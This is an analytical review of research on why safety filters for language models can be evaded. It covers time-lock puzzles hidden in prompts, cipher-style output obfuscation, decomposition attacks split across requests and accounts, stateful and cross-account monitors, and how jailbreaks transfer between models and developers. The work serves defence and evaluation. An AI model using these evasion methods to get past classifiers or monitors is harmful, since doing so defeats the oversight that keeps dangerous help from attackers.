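Suppose the library assistant also writes computer programs, and the library forbids any program that prints the novel's ending. A patron asks for one that runs a long calculation and prints the ending only if the calculation finishes. To judge this program, the filter must determine whether the calculation ever finishes. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs, and which Kang and colleagues had already compared to filtering prompts. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this limit to every rule about what programs compute, provided that some programs break the rule and others don't.

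Glukhov and colleagues concede that this doesn't strictly apply to real services, because computers have limited memory and models write answers of limited length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out exactly when it does apply. If a model can produce every possible text of any length, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a perfect filter always exists in principle. It could be a list of the forbidden answers, though it's possible that nobody knows how to compile it.

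### Answers that the reader can decode

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument is meant to hold even for answers of limited length. It has four premises:

1. The rules forbid some answers because of what they mean, and permit others.
2. If an answer is forbidden, any rewritten version that the user can turn back into the original is forbidden too.
3. The model can apply any reversible rewriting that the user describes.
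4. The filter receives only the answer and doesn't know which rewritings the user can reverse.

It follows that the filter must either permit every answer or block every answer. In symbols, let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length n, P the permitted ones, and g a reversible rewriting. The second premise is that if x is not in P, then g(x) is not in P either. The theorem is that

P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ.

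To prove this, suppose the library permits "We close at six" and forbids "Marta marries the ferryman". Let g swap these two sentences and leave all others unchanged. A patron who knows about the swap can read "We close at six" as the forbidden ending, so the library has to forbid that sentence too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence, so the library has to forbid them all.

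The argument is valid, but it requires the filter to block a sentence merely because it could be a disguise. In the earlier example, the sentence about Elizabeth and Darcy had a 0.01 chance of revealing the forbidden ending, and the output classifier released it. A developer who accepts occasional mistakes doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out only a filter that never makes mistakes.

The patron also learns very little from the swap. They have to write out the forbidden sentence to request it, so the reply reveals only whether that sentence is true. Someone who wants a page of instructions doesn't yet know what the page contains, so they need a general rule, such as a cipher or a list of code words, which a filter is more likely to notice.

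No model can follow every rule for rewriting text either, because most rules have no short description. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters, and an arbitrary rule for scrambling them would need a table with a row for each. But attackers only need simple rules, and models have become better at following those. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues admitted that models made too many mistakes to satisfy their assumption, but expected code interpreters and other tools to help. The stronger Claude models now read ciphers much better, so the assumption is probably close enough to true for the rewriting that attackers use.

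The proof's more important limit is that it assumes the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover a filter that judges the prompt and answer together, although such a filter would still face the problem of predicting what programs do. Their theorem is therefore an argument against relying on output classifiers, and that argument is largely the same as Anthropic's reasons for replacing them with exchange classifiers.

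### Puzzles that take time to open

Ball and colleagues' main theorem is about prompts. It relies on a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. The puzzle is quick to make.

One kind of puzzle uses repeated squaring. The person setting it chooses two prime numbers, say 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16.

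The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. By Euler's theorem, the maker can replace 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16.

The shortcut saves little here, but with a billion squarings and primes hundreds of digits long, the maker needs only a few thousand steps, while everyone else has to do all billion squarings in order. Cryptographers believe that nobody can skip these squarings without knowing the primes, and that using many computers at once doesn't help, but nobody has proved it.

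Ball and colleagues assume the following:

1. The model can do far more computation than the filter.
2. The developer can train the filter by querying the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internals when it judges a prompt.
3. The filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts, which vary a lot.
4. Time-lock puzzles of this kind are secure.

For any varied source of innocent prompts, there is provably some model, and a way to write harmful prompts for it, that get past every filter running much faster than the model. The model can recover the harmful request and answer it, but the filter has practically no way to tell the prompt from an innocent one.

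In the proof, the puzzle is hidden in a prompt that looks ordinary. A program that imitates library patrons would choose its words partly at random. The proof replaces those random choices with the puzzle, which itself looks random, and the program produces an ordinary question, perhaps about whether the novel has a film. The model in the theorem can recover the puzzle from the words, solve it and answer the request inside. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without solving it, the filter cannot detect that the prompt contains one.

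In the formal version, t is roughly the time the model takes per token and λ sets the size of the puzzle. There is some number ε between 0 and 1 such that, for any filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε,

|P(blocks a hidden request) − P(blocks an innocent prompt)| ≤ λ^(−c)

for some positive c. The right-hand side shrinks as the puzzle gets larger. If a filter blocks 0.1% of innocent prompts, it will therefore block barely more than 0.1% of the hidden requests.

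### How much weaker the filter has to be

The exponent ε limits the theorem to filters that do far less computation than the model. If ε were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply only to filters that take well under a million steps. It doesn't cover a classifier that does a third or a tenth as much computation as the model, though a stronger assumption about repeated squaring might extend it to some of these.

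*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, nevertheless concludes that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's own and access to its internals. It adds that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. That may be good policy, but it goes beyond the formal theorem, which also doesn't show that a filter with those resources would succeed.

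Comparing the filter's size with the guarded model's may understate the imbalance between them, because the guarded model can also reason at length before it answers. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) attributes many jailbreaks to this imbalance, which reconstruction attacks also exploit.

### A model built to fail

The theorem also requires an unusual model, one that looks for a hidden puzzle in every prompt, solves any it finds and obeys the result. Ball and colleagues admit that this may seem contrived, but argue that one such model is enough. An outside body that can't inspect a company's model would need a filter that works on every possible model, and the theorem shows that no fast filter does.

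This is a good argument about regulators, but it is weaker for a developer such as Anthropic, which needs a filter for its own model, knows how it trained that model and can keep testing the two together. The theorem doesn't show that Claude, or any other existing model, has such a weakness.

Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by exploiting a flaw that researchers had considered mostly theoretical. They also report that attacks inspired by their idea have got past real filters and some production models. Those results support the general concern about unequal computing power, but they don't show that the theorem's strict conclusion holds for those systems.

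Ball and colleagues prove that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even one with more computing power than the model. The proof needs only the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This result is closer to one real case, in which attackers fine-tune a model to use a cipher and so share a key with it, though the simple ciphers in those fine-tuning experiments are much easier to break than the encryption in the proof.

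### Harm that appears only later

Ball and colleagues prove a different result for output filters. Here the filter receives both the prompt and the answer, and may even run for longer than the model. They also assume there is a measure of harm that neither the filter nor the model can consult, because it represents what eventually happens in the world.

There is a proof that for every model, there is another model with a similar running time, and a measure of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's ordinary ones. Each harmful answer contains a puzzle that would take the filter far too long to solve. The measure of harm has no such time limit, so it can take into account the content hidden in the puzzle.

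Ball and colleagues choose the measure of harm to make their proof work, and they note that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients, but an expert can immediately recognise plain instructions for a chemical weapon.

The 2025 paper's theorem doesn't cover a user who disguises those instructions with a code defined in the prompt, where an exchange classifier can read it. In the theorem's formal statement, the hidden harmful message is not a prompt in the usual sense.

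### Worst cases and ordinary attackers

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". This is a fair summary if "completely safe" means safe against every possible attack on every possible model, but it doesn't imply that filters usually fail.

Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden answer and almost never blocks a permitted one. It releases only the answers on a long enough list of the most common permitted ones. Nobody could build this filter for a chatbot, but its existence means that the undecidability results set no minimum for the average error.

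A low average error can still be useless against attackers. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and every attack succeeds, a filter can be right 99.99% of the time without stopping anyone. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × L,

where α is the share of uses by attackers, σ is their chance of getting a forbidden answer past the filter, and L is the minimum loss when they do. The theorems don't determine σ for the attackers a service actually faces. Nothing in them predicts whether a search for a jailbreak will take 30 hours, as it did against Anthropic's production system, or 30 minutes.

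Some rules can be enforced perfectly. If a library forbids its assistant to delete catalogue records, a monitor can watch for that action and stop it, without predicting anything from a program's text. Amer and colleagues prove that this works whenever the monitor can observe and stop every action. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing computer security's access controls, which limit what an untrusted user can make a system do. These methods help less with dangerous information, because delivering the text is itself the harmful act.

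### Blocking whatever the filter cannot read

A developer could avoid much of this by blocking any text that the filter can't interpret. Sharma and colleagues told their prompted classifier to do this with answers. But on a general service, many innocent users send such text. Programmers paste encoded files and compressed code, biologists paste gene sequences, and some users write in languages that a small classifier handles poorly. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 conversations contain harmless text that the filter can't read, and two contain a disguised attack. Blocking all 202 would stop both attacks but also block 200 harmless conversations. That refusal rate, about 2%, is twenty times the 0.1% at which Anthropic compared its classifiers.

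Some of the blocked requests would also have made people safer. For example, an office worker might paste a suspicious encoded message into a chatbot to ask whether it is malicious. Amer and colleagues warn that over-blocking can withhold warnings and remedies, so a developer can't assume that extra refusals are harmless.

A ban on unreadable text also misses disguises that read naturally. Ball and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no rule based on suspicious appearance will work, because their hidden requests look just like innocent prompts. Rewriting prompts before the model receives them could destroy a hidden message while keeping the meaning. Ball and colleagues prove that this defense can fail too, if text can be marked in a way that survives the rewriting. Nobody has yet built a mark that provably survives every edit.

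The strictest option is to release only answers that the developer has approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues describe a version that uses fixed templates, such as "Provide a summary of the email from [Sender]". People can check every template, and a disguised answer is very unlikely to match one by chance. This could suit an email assistant with a few dozen functions. But if both the requests and the answers come from fixed lists, the developer could replace the language model with a lookup table, and users would lose most of what they wanted from the model.

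### A filter that shares the model's computation

Neither theorem rules out a filter inside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes external filters as the best option for someone who can't inspect the model, but notes that they miss everything that happens inside it. A linear probe doesn't have this limitation because it reads the model's internal activations.

The argument from unequal computing power doesn't obviously apply to a probe that reads the model's internal activations. In Ball and colleagues' main theorem, the model has to solve a puzzle before it can answer the request hidden inside. Once it has, a probe might detect the request without repeating that work. An external classifier could get some of the same benefit if the model wrote out the hidden request in its reasoning and the classifier could read that reasoning.

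None of these papers proves that a filter with access to the model's internals would be reliable. Ball and colleagues' theorem covers only filters without that access. They conclude that access is necessary, but it may not be sufficient. Glukhov and colleagues leave out methods that use internal representations, and doubt that anyone could easily guarantee the reliability of such methods. Amer and colleagues treat probes as evidence about particular systems, which cannot by itself support a general guarantee.

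A probe can fail in two obvious ways. An attacker may be able to disguise the activations, as earlier experiments found. The activations may also contain no sign that the answer is harmful, for example if the model writes the biased business plan without detecting the bias.

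## Splitting a task over separate requests

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task across separate requests. The library patron who asked about the ferry and the ring, then worked out the ending at home, could also ask who has moved into the ferryman's house. The library would let its assistant answer all three questions because no single answer reveals the marriage.

A reconstruction prompt contains the whole request, but here no single exchange does. In the earlier notation, with xᵢ and yᵢ for the prompt and answer in the patron's i-th conversation and C for whatever the patron does with the answers at home,

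s(xᵢ, yᵢ) < τ for every i, but s(C(y₁, …, yₙ)) ≥ τ.

The low scores are correct. A perfect exchange classifier would give them too, and so would a perfect probe inside the guarded model.

### Help from a stronger model

Two papers from 2024 introduced the idea for language models. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, by Glukhov, Han and colleagues, formalises how forbidden information can leak through a combination of permitted answers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, describes an attacker with access to both a weak model without safeguards and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits up the task, the strong model answers the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and the weak model assembles the result.

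Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, object that the earlier experiments used tasks that had to be checked by hand or that strong models answer when asked directly. An attacker gains nothing by splitting a question the model would have answered anyway. They therefore looked for questions that a weak model gets wrong, a well-guarded model refuses, and strong models without such refusals answer the same way. Only about 1% of their machine-written candidates passed all three filters, which left 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and a smaller set in cybersecurity.

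GPT-5 refused nearly all of the biology questions when asked them directly, so it scored 1.3%. The best of four conventional jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to between 45% and 51%. Guessing would give about 25%, so splitting gave the attackers real help, though it was far from reliable. Splitting had a smaller advantage over jailbreaks on models that refused less, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro the jailbreaks did slightly better.

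The gain also depends on how capable the attacker's own model is. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored 73% on these questions by itself, 73% with help from GPT-5, and 85% with help from Gemini 2.5. The comparison should still matter for models newer than these 2025 ones, because an attacker has reason to target a guarded model only for what it does better than a model they can download.

People have used this kind of attack outside experiments. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts. OpenAI had earlier described people who used its models at each stage of applying for jobs under false identities, where a single request, such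 as one for a cover letter, contains nothing for a filter to flag.

### Filters that check one request at a time

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built DecompBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as databases, code repositories and messaging systems. They started from 101 hand-written plans for harmful tasks, rewrote each step as a neutral action that the tools allow, and had a language model turn the results into 253 realistic requests. Another prompted model then split each request into three to nine pieces, six on average. Agents from leading developers often refused the whole tasks but seldom refused the pieces.

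Three guard models (published classifiers that filter requests) judged about 97% of the pieces harmless when reading each one alone. If flags on different pieces were independent, a task split into six pieces would have about a 17% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.97⁶). This offers some protection, but an attacker could reword the flagged piece and try again. Kothamasu and colleagues leave defences to future work, so DecompBench doesn't yet measure how much a monitor that sees several pieces would catch.

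Training a filter on examples of an attack improves detection, but the filter still makes errors. Using the biology questions, Brown and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, could tell prompts derived from refused questions apart from those derived from permitted ones. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for split questions. Training on examples of each attack raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

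### Monitors that remember earlier requests

A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones. If it checks only a user's most recent messages, the user can push the evidence out of that window by chatting about other things. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a classifier judge them together. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the classifier, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller Llama Guard. Attackers could still increase false alarms by diluting their requests with many innocent ones, and the method assumes that a user keeps the same account.

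Detection looks much easier in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, where the split requests all arrive in one conversation. The benchmark has about 6,200 agent transcripts covering decomposition attacks and prompt injection, in which a harmful instruction arrives through a tool such as an email inbox. Most of the 17 monitor configurations they tested caught between 78% and 96% of the decomposition attacks, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

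The monitor at the bottom of that range judged each of the agent's actions separately, without seeing the rest of the conversation. It still caught 78% of the attacks, which would be unlikely if every step had been harmless, and the researchers found that agents often did something concretely harmful well before the final step. Many of these attacks are therefore easier to catch than the ones a stateful monitor is meant for. A 10% false-alarm rate is also a hundred times the 0.1% of traffic that Anthropic's classifiers refused in its comparisons.

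The monitors were worse at timing their warnings than at detecting attacks. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only when the first warning came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it had carried out the whole task. The monitors met this standard in only 14% to 50% of the attacks, and they failed mostly by warning too early, during preparation. A cautious developer may want early warnings. But with most underlying models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent was about to refuse anyway.

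None of this helps if the attacker uses several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests from different users. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. A second model converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system adds it to the cluster of earlier requests closest to it.
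3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, from any account.
4. When several moderately suspicious requests have built up, or one is very suspicious, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

Comparing a new request with cluster averages takes far less work than comparing it with every past conversation, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

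To test the new monitor, the researchers wrote an attack in which one agent hands out pieces of a cybersecurity exercise to other agents that aren't told the aim. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks. The new monitor caught it up to 31% earlier than well-tuned ordinary monitors, usually before the most harmful stages. It also caught some ordinary jailbreaks, because people testing a jailbreak tend to send variants of it from several accounts.

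This is the best evidence that a service can detect an attack spread across accounts. However, the attacks were hidden among only 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, far fewer than real services handle, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as that ratio grew. The harmless conversations were also ordinary coding and web tasks, and the researchers did not look for innocent users who happened to need the same pieces as the attacker.

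### Linked requests and pooled answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses those innocent users and distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect through an account, payment details, timing or network data. An access coalition is whoever can combine a set of answers. The two often differ, since one attacker can use five accounts, and fifty employees who never share answers can use one office account. A stateful monitor has to work with linkable groups, although the harm depends on the access coalition.

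Suppose the library receives three questions from three new accounts, about the ferry, the ring and the house. They could come from three strangers, each curious about one detail, or from one patron who opened all three accounts. The questions, accounts, times and answers are identical in both cases, so a monitor that uses only this information must make the same decisions in both. If it allows all three questions, the single patron learns the ending, but none of the three strangers does.

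The same reasoning applies to everything the service could compute from those requests, including draft answers, classifier scores and the guarded model's activations. Sun and colleagues prove this formally. A better model can predict more precisely what each answer could be used for, but it can't infer from the records who will combine the answers.

That doesn't yet make defence impossible, because the service can refuse one of the pieces to everyone. Suppose that during the attack, innocent patrons ask about the ferry 40 times, the ring 25 times and the house 10 times. Refusing to talk about the house stops the attack at a cost of ten false blocks. If the library does this in a random half of cases, the attack succeeds half the time and the average cost is five. In general, if nothing in the records separates the attacker from the innocent users and each piece gets one attempt, the lowest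 possible success rate is

success = max(0, 1 − B / D),

where B is the expected number of innocent requests blocked and D is the number the service would have to block to stop every attack. Here D is 10. For several tasks, the service adds up the cheapest piece of each.

### When grouping makes defence possible

The service does much better if it can recognise innocent users. Suppose most questions about the house come from a long-standing reading group with one account. The library can refuse each new account's first question about the house and allow later ones. The reading group loses one question, and an attacker who asks only once, from a new account, gets no answer.

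Sun and colleagues used 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions to calculate how many innocent requests must be blocked to stop every attack. If innocent users also arrive through new accounts every time, the share is 17.54%. If they return through stable accounts, it is about 0.80%, or one blocked request for each of the 91 tasks. The real share is presumably somewhere between the two, but there is no public data to show where.

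### Why retries remove the advantage

An attacker who gets a refusal can open another account and ask again. To keep that attacker out, the service has to refuse every attempt, and because it can't tell the two apart, it has to refuse every attempt by some innocent users too. If a limit on false blocks counts each refused request, it now runs out sooner. With β for the share of innocent requests blocked, R for the number of attempts allowed per piece, and d for the share that would have to be blocked to stop every attack if nobody retried, the lowest possible success rate becomes

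success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β))).

If the service blocks 1% of innocent requests in the favourable case, where d is 0.80%, no attack succeeds with one attempt per piece. With two attempts per piece, 37% of attacks succeed, and with sixteen, 92% do.

This result depends on how the service counts wrongly blocked tasks. Sun and colleagues also derive the limit for a service that counts each innocent user's task once, and only if every attempt at it fails. The success rate is then 1 − f/d, where f is the share of innocent tasks blocked in this way, and retries don't change it. Someone who never gets an answer has arguably suffered one harm, however many times the service refused them. So the theorem is less damaging to stateful monitors than the 92% figure suggests.

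Retries also let the attacker learn which versions of a request get through, while the service never finds out whether it refused an attacker or an innocent user. Suppose a task has three pieces, and each attempt at a piece has an independent 20% chance of passing. With one attempt each, the attacker gets all three less than 1% of the time (0.2³). With ten attempts each, the attacker gets all three about 71% of the time, or (1 − 0.8¹⁰)³. The service can prevent this only by blocking at least one piece however it is worded, which would also block that piece for innocent users.

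### Ten policies under two caps

To test actual monitors, Sun and colleagues wrote synthetic cyberattack tasks and ran them only in a sandbox. Each task had to be one that two commercial models refused when given it whole and that the attacker's own model couldn't do alone. Only 262 of the 491 tasks could be completed by splitting them, even with nothing blocking the requests. In the rest, at least one piece didn't work or the pieces didn't fit together.

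The main set contained the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten matching innocent requests. An innocent request counted as a match only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The researchers used most of the tasks to train the defences and set their thresholds, and kept 21 for the final evaluation. A usable policy could block at most 1% of the matching innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

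All ten policies failed, though one applied no defence and another used information that no real service would have. The table shows selected results for one attempt per piece, along with a hypothetical policy based on knowing who will pool the answers.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best real monitor within both caps | 97.6% | 0.64% |
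| Most protective real monitor, over the cap | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Exact knowledge of what every request provides | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knowledge of who will pool the answers | 0% | 0% |

On 23 further tasks of kinds new to the defences, the monitors that stayed within the caps let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt. When there were many innocent requests for the same functions, a second attempt raised this to 100%.

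The results for the real monitors call for some caution because those that relied on a language model used one with only 2 billion parameters. Four of them also read only the first 400 characters of each request, which in nearly all the innocent requests were background text that preceded the question. One of the four, an adaptation of the cross-account monitor by Brown and colleagues, blocked nothing at the threshold chosen for it. This isn't a fair test of the original monitor, which used a much stronger model.

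The policy with exact knowledge is more informative because it can't misread a request. When it kept one record for all users, it refused any answer that would complete a task, but this also blocked more than a fifth of the matching innocent requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, attackers with new accounts always succeeded.

However, the experiment was designed to make detection hard. The researchers rotated which of several matching requests belonged to the attacker, so that no monitor could succeed by recognising an attacker's style. This is the right way to test the theory, but it doesn't show how often innocent people make the same requests in practice. When each of the attacker's requests had only one innocent match, the best monitor within the caps held attackers to a success rate of 40% on the first attempt and 84% with up to five attempts. A stateful monitor may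 therefore do better in specialised fields, where fewer people need the pieces, than in programming.

### How a total can hide the cost

The 1% cap applies only to matching requests, and a service's overall rate of false blocks can look very different. Sun and colleagues give the relation as

total = p × m + (1 − p) × b,

where p is the share of innocent requests that match some piece of a harmful task, m is the share of those that the monitor blocks, and b is the share of other innocent requests that it blocks.

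Suppose the library receives 10,000 innocent questions in a month, and 200 of them concern the ferry, the ring or the house. A monitor that blocks 20% of those 200 and 0.1% of the rest blocks about 50 innocent questions, or 0.5% of the total (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.001). Of those 50, 40 come from people interested in this one novel, who have one in five of their questions blocked even though the overall rate is low.

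The effect was more extreme in one experiment, where a monitor blocked 16.3% of matching requests. These made up only 0.061% of innocent traffic, so the monitor's overall block rate on that traffic was 0.015%, lower than the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's production system. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would think the monitor excellent, even though security engineers might find it unusable.

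Relaxing the 1% cap helped less than one might hope. When Sun and colleagues allowed 10% of matching requests to be blocked, the best real monitor on the main tasks still let through 68% of attacks. One could still argue that 1% is too strict, since a developer might reasonably inconvenience a small group to prevent a serious attack. Anthropic already accepts many false alarms on cybersecurity to have a safety margin.

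### Identity checks, fees and limits on use

Separate requests don't show who will combine the answers, so remedies must either provide evidence of this or limit what anyone can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues list several, including payment, rate limits, restricted tools and reliable links between accounts, but tested none of them.

A fee for new accounts would have to be high to deter attackers. On the unfamiliar tasks, attackers who could try each piece up to five times needed an average of 3.5 to 5.4 requests per task, each from a new identity. At $10 an account, that adds $35 to $54 to the cost of an attack, which would deter a student more than a criminal group. Fees should work better against campaigns that need hundreds of requests.

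Verifying identity is a stronger defense, because an attacker would need documents from several people to open several accounts. Brown and colleagues, whose per-user monitor depends on stable accounts, suggest that developers could borrow from the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. They add that constantly switching accounts can itself look suspicious. Anthropic's response to the espionage campaign shows that banning accounts is feasible, though attackers keep any answers they received before the ban.

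Identity checks still leave gaps. Several verified people can share their answers, and criminals can buy or steal accounts. Kothamasu and colleagues note that an attacker can also take different pieces of the task to different companies, so no single service receives all the requests, even if it has verified its customers' identities. Closing that gap would require competing developers to share data about their users, which would be much more intrusive than identity checks.

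Linking requests already reduces privacy considerably. The service has to keep people's conversations and compare them, and many users ask chatbots about their health or legal troubles. A monitor that works across accounts might also refuse one person's question because of what strangers had asked. Privacy-preserving credentials, which let people prove that they hold only one account without revealing their names, would prevent some of this loss of privacy, but the service could still connect everything that one person asks.

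Identity checks also exclude people who have no accepted documents or bank card, and those, such as journalists and dissidents, who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Requiring verification only for the most dangerous capabilities would affect far fewer users and seems the most proportionate option. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because each piece of a decomposition attack is by definition something the service lets ordinary users have.

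Limiting how people use the answers avoids some of these difficulties. If an agent runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can restrict it to systems that the customer has shown they own, whatever the separate requests look like. This works well against cyberattacks, which need actions as well as knowledge. However, customers must prove ownership before doing legitimate security work, and they can still copy code and run it elsewhere. Dangerous information is harder to control this way, because the user can combine the answers on paper.

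## Transfer between questions, models and developers

Finding an attack takes time, so an attack is more useful to the attacker if it also works elsewhere, which researchers call transfer. Suppose a library patron gets the assistant to reveal how a novel ends by calling Marta "Elizabeth" and the ferryman "Darcy". The patron may then want the ending of another forbidden novel, the library may replace its filter or its assistant, or the patron may try the same trick at a different library. An attack can keep working after any one of these changes and fail after the others.

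### Four meanings of transfer

| What changes | What stays the same | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The whole system | Success on questions that played no part in developing or choosing the attack |
| The classifier | The guarded model and the questions | A classifier that the attacker never queried passes the same prompts and answers |
| The guarded model | The classifier and the questions | A different model gives useful answers to the same prompts |
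| The developer's whole system | The attack and the questions | The unchanged attack works on another company's service with every safeguard switched on |

A transfer rate also depends on which attacks the researchers count. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) counts only prompts that already work well on the original model. If A is the set of prompts that reach some minimum strength there, then

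transfer rate = (1 / |A|) × Σ success(p, new model), summed over every prompt p in A.

Suppose the patron has 100 prompts, and 20 of them work reliably on the first library's assistant. If 9 of those 20 also work on the second library's assistant, the transfer rate is 45%, although those 9 are only 9% of all the prompts. The second assistant might have answered some of the questions even without the disguise, and those answers aren't evidence of transfer. The same study found that weak graders often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, which makes transfer look more common than it is.

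Transfer to another developer's system is usually the hardest because several parts change at once. If a disguised prompt has a 60% chance of passing the new filters, and the new model then gives a useful answer half the time, the attack works 30% of the time. If it fails, attackers and researchers may not know which part stopped it.

### Why the two attacks might carry over

Some attacks depend on the internal details of one model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes an experiment with "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers that researchers feed directly into a model in place of words. Across eight language models, soft prompts developed on one model mostly failed to increase harmful output from others with internal representations of the same size. Text attacks have transferred much better in other studies.

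Reconstruction and output obfuscation consist entirely of text, so they avoid this obstacle. They also rely on abilities that most capable models have, such as joining details from four catalogue cards or using one name in place of another. A developer can't easily remove these abilities without making the model worse for everyone.

Many services also divide the checking in the same way. An output classifier that receives only "Elizabeth marries Darcy at the end" lacks the information it needs to judge the sentence. The sentence gets a low score because innocent users often get the same answer, so a different company's classifier would have the same problem if its users asked similar questions.

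This reasoning applies less well to reconstruction, because an input classifier receives all the pieces. An attack that beats a small classifier at one company could fail against a larger one at another, even if both companies divide the work in the same way.

### Why they might not

A developer might not use separate input and output classifiers. As Cunningham and colleagues expected, an attack that relies on the output classifier not seeing the prompt loses its main advantage against an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together.

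Different thresholds can also stop an attack from transferring. Suppose two libraries buy the same filter, which gives a disguised question a score of 0.40. If one library sets its threshold at 0.50 and the other at 0.35, only the second blocks the question.

Disguising a forbidden subject as an innocent one works at a new service only if that service also permits the innocent subject. The "Elizabeth" trick fails at a school library that forbids its assistant to give away any classic novel. Talk of food flavourings might get past the classifiers on a general chatbot but look out of place on a service that only helps people file taxes.

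A direct test of transfer between developers would take a reconstruction or output obfuscation attack that beat one developer's classifiers and run it unchanged on another's system. Nobody seems to have published one, so the evidence comes from related attacks and from experiments that change only one part of the system.

### New questions

There is good evidence that attacks can carry over to new questions. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in February 2026, reports that an automated attack worked against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 on biological questions that were not used to develop the attack.

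This is strong evidence of transfer between questions, but it doesn't show that one attack works on both developers' classifiers. The institute ran a separate search against each developer's classifiers, so only the search method transferred between developers.

The searches took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and triggered a great many flags. The institute used accounts that the developers had exempted from bans. It says repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned, and it recommends monitoring for patterns across many requests. However, such monitoring would have less to detect if someone else did the searching and the attacker received only the finished jailbreak.

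The test on Anthropic's live system took place on 27 November 2025, before the December trial of the probe-based system, so it doesn't show how well the newer design would resist the same kind of search. Both companies have since added protections against this attack.

An attack that works on new questions may still work in only one subject. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, tested combinations of known jailbreak techniques on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Most of the randomly assembled combinations that worked reliably did so in only one domain. Combinations that an experienced tester chose were more likely to work in three or more.

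A combination counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests, after two rounds of screening on 8 and then 24 of them. The final count includes the screening requests, which could slightly inflate the success rates. But even a combination that succeeded on all 32 of those would need to succeed on 22 of the other 40 to reach 75%, so every universal combination worked on more than half of the requests that weren't used to select it.

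Attacks probably work less well on some questions than on others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examines nonsensical strings that attackers append to prompts. It finds three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer, one of which is a property of the prompt without the string.

### New classifiers

Two classifiers can give very different results on the same disguised text. In the cipher experiments by Youstra and colleagues, a Claude model prompted to detect ciphers flagged every question that looked like gibberish, while OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none. An attacker who had practised only on the moderation filter would have learned almost nothing about the Claude monitor.

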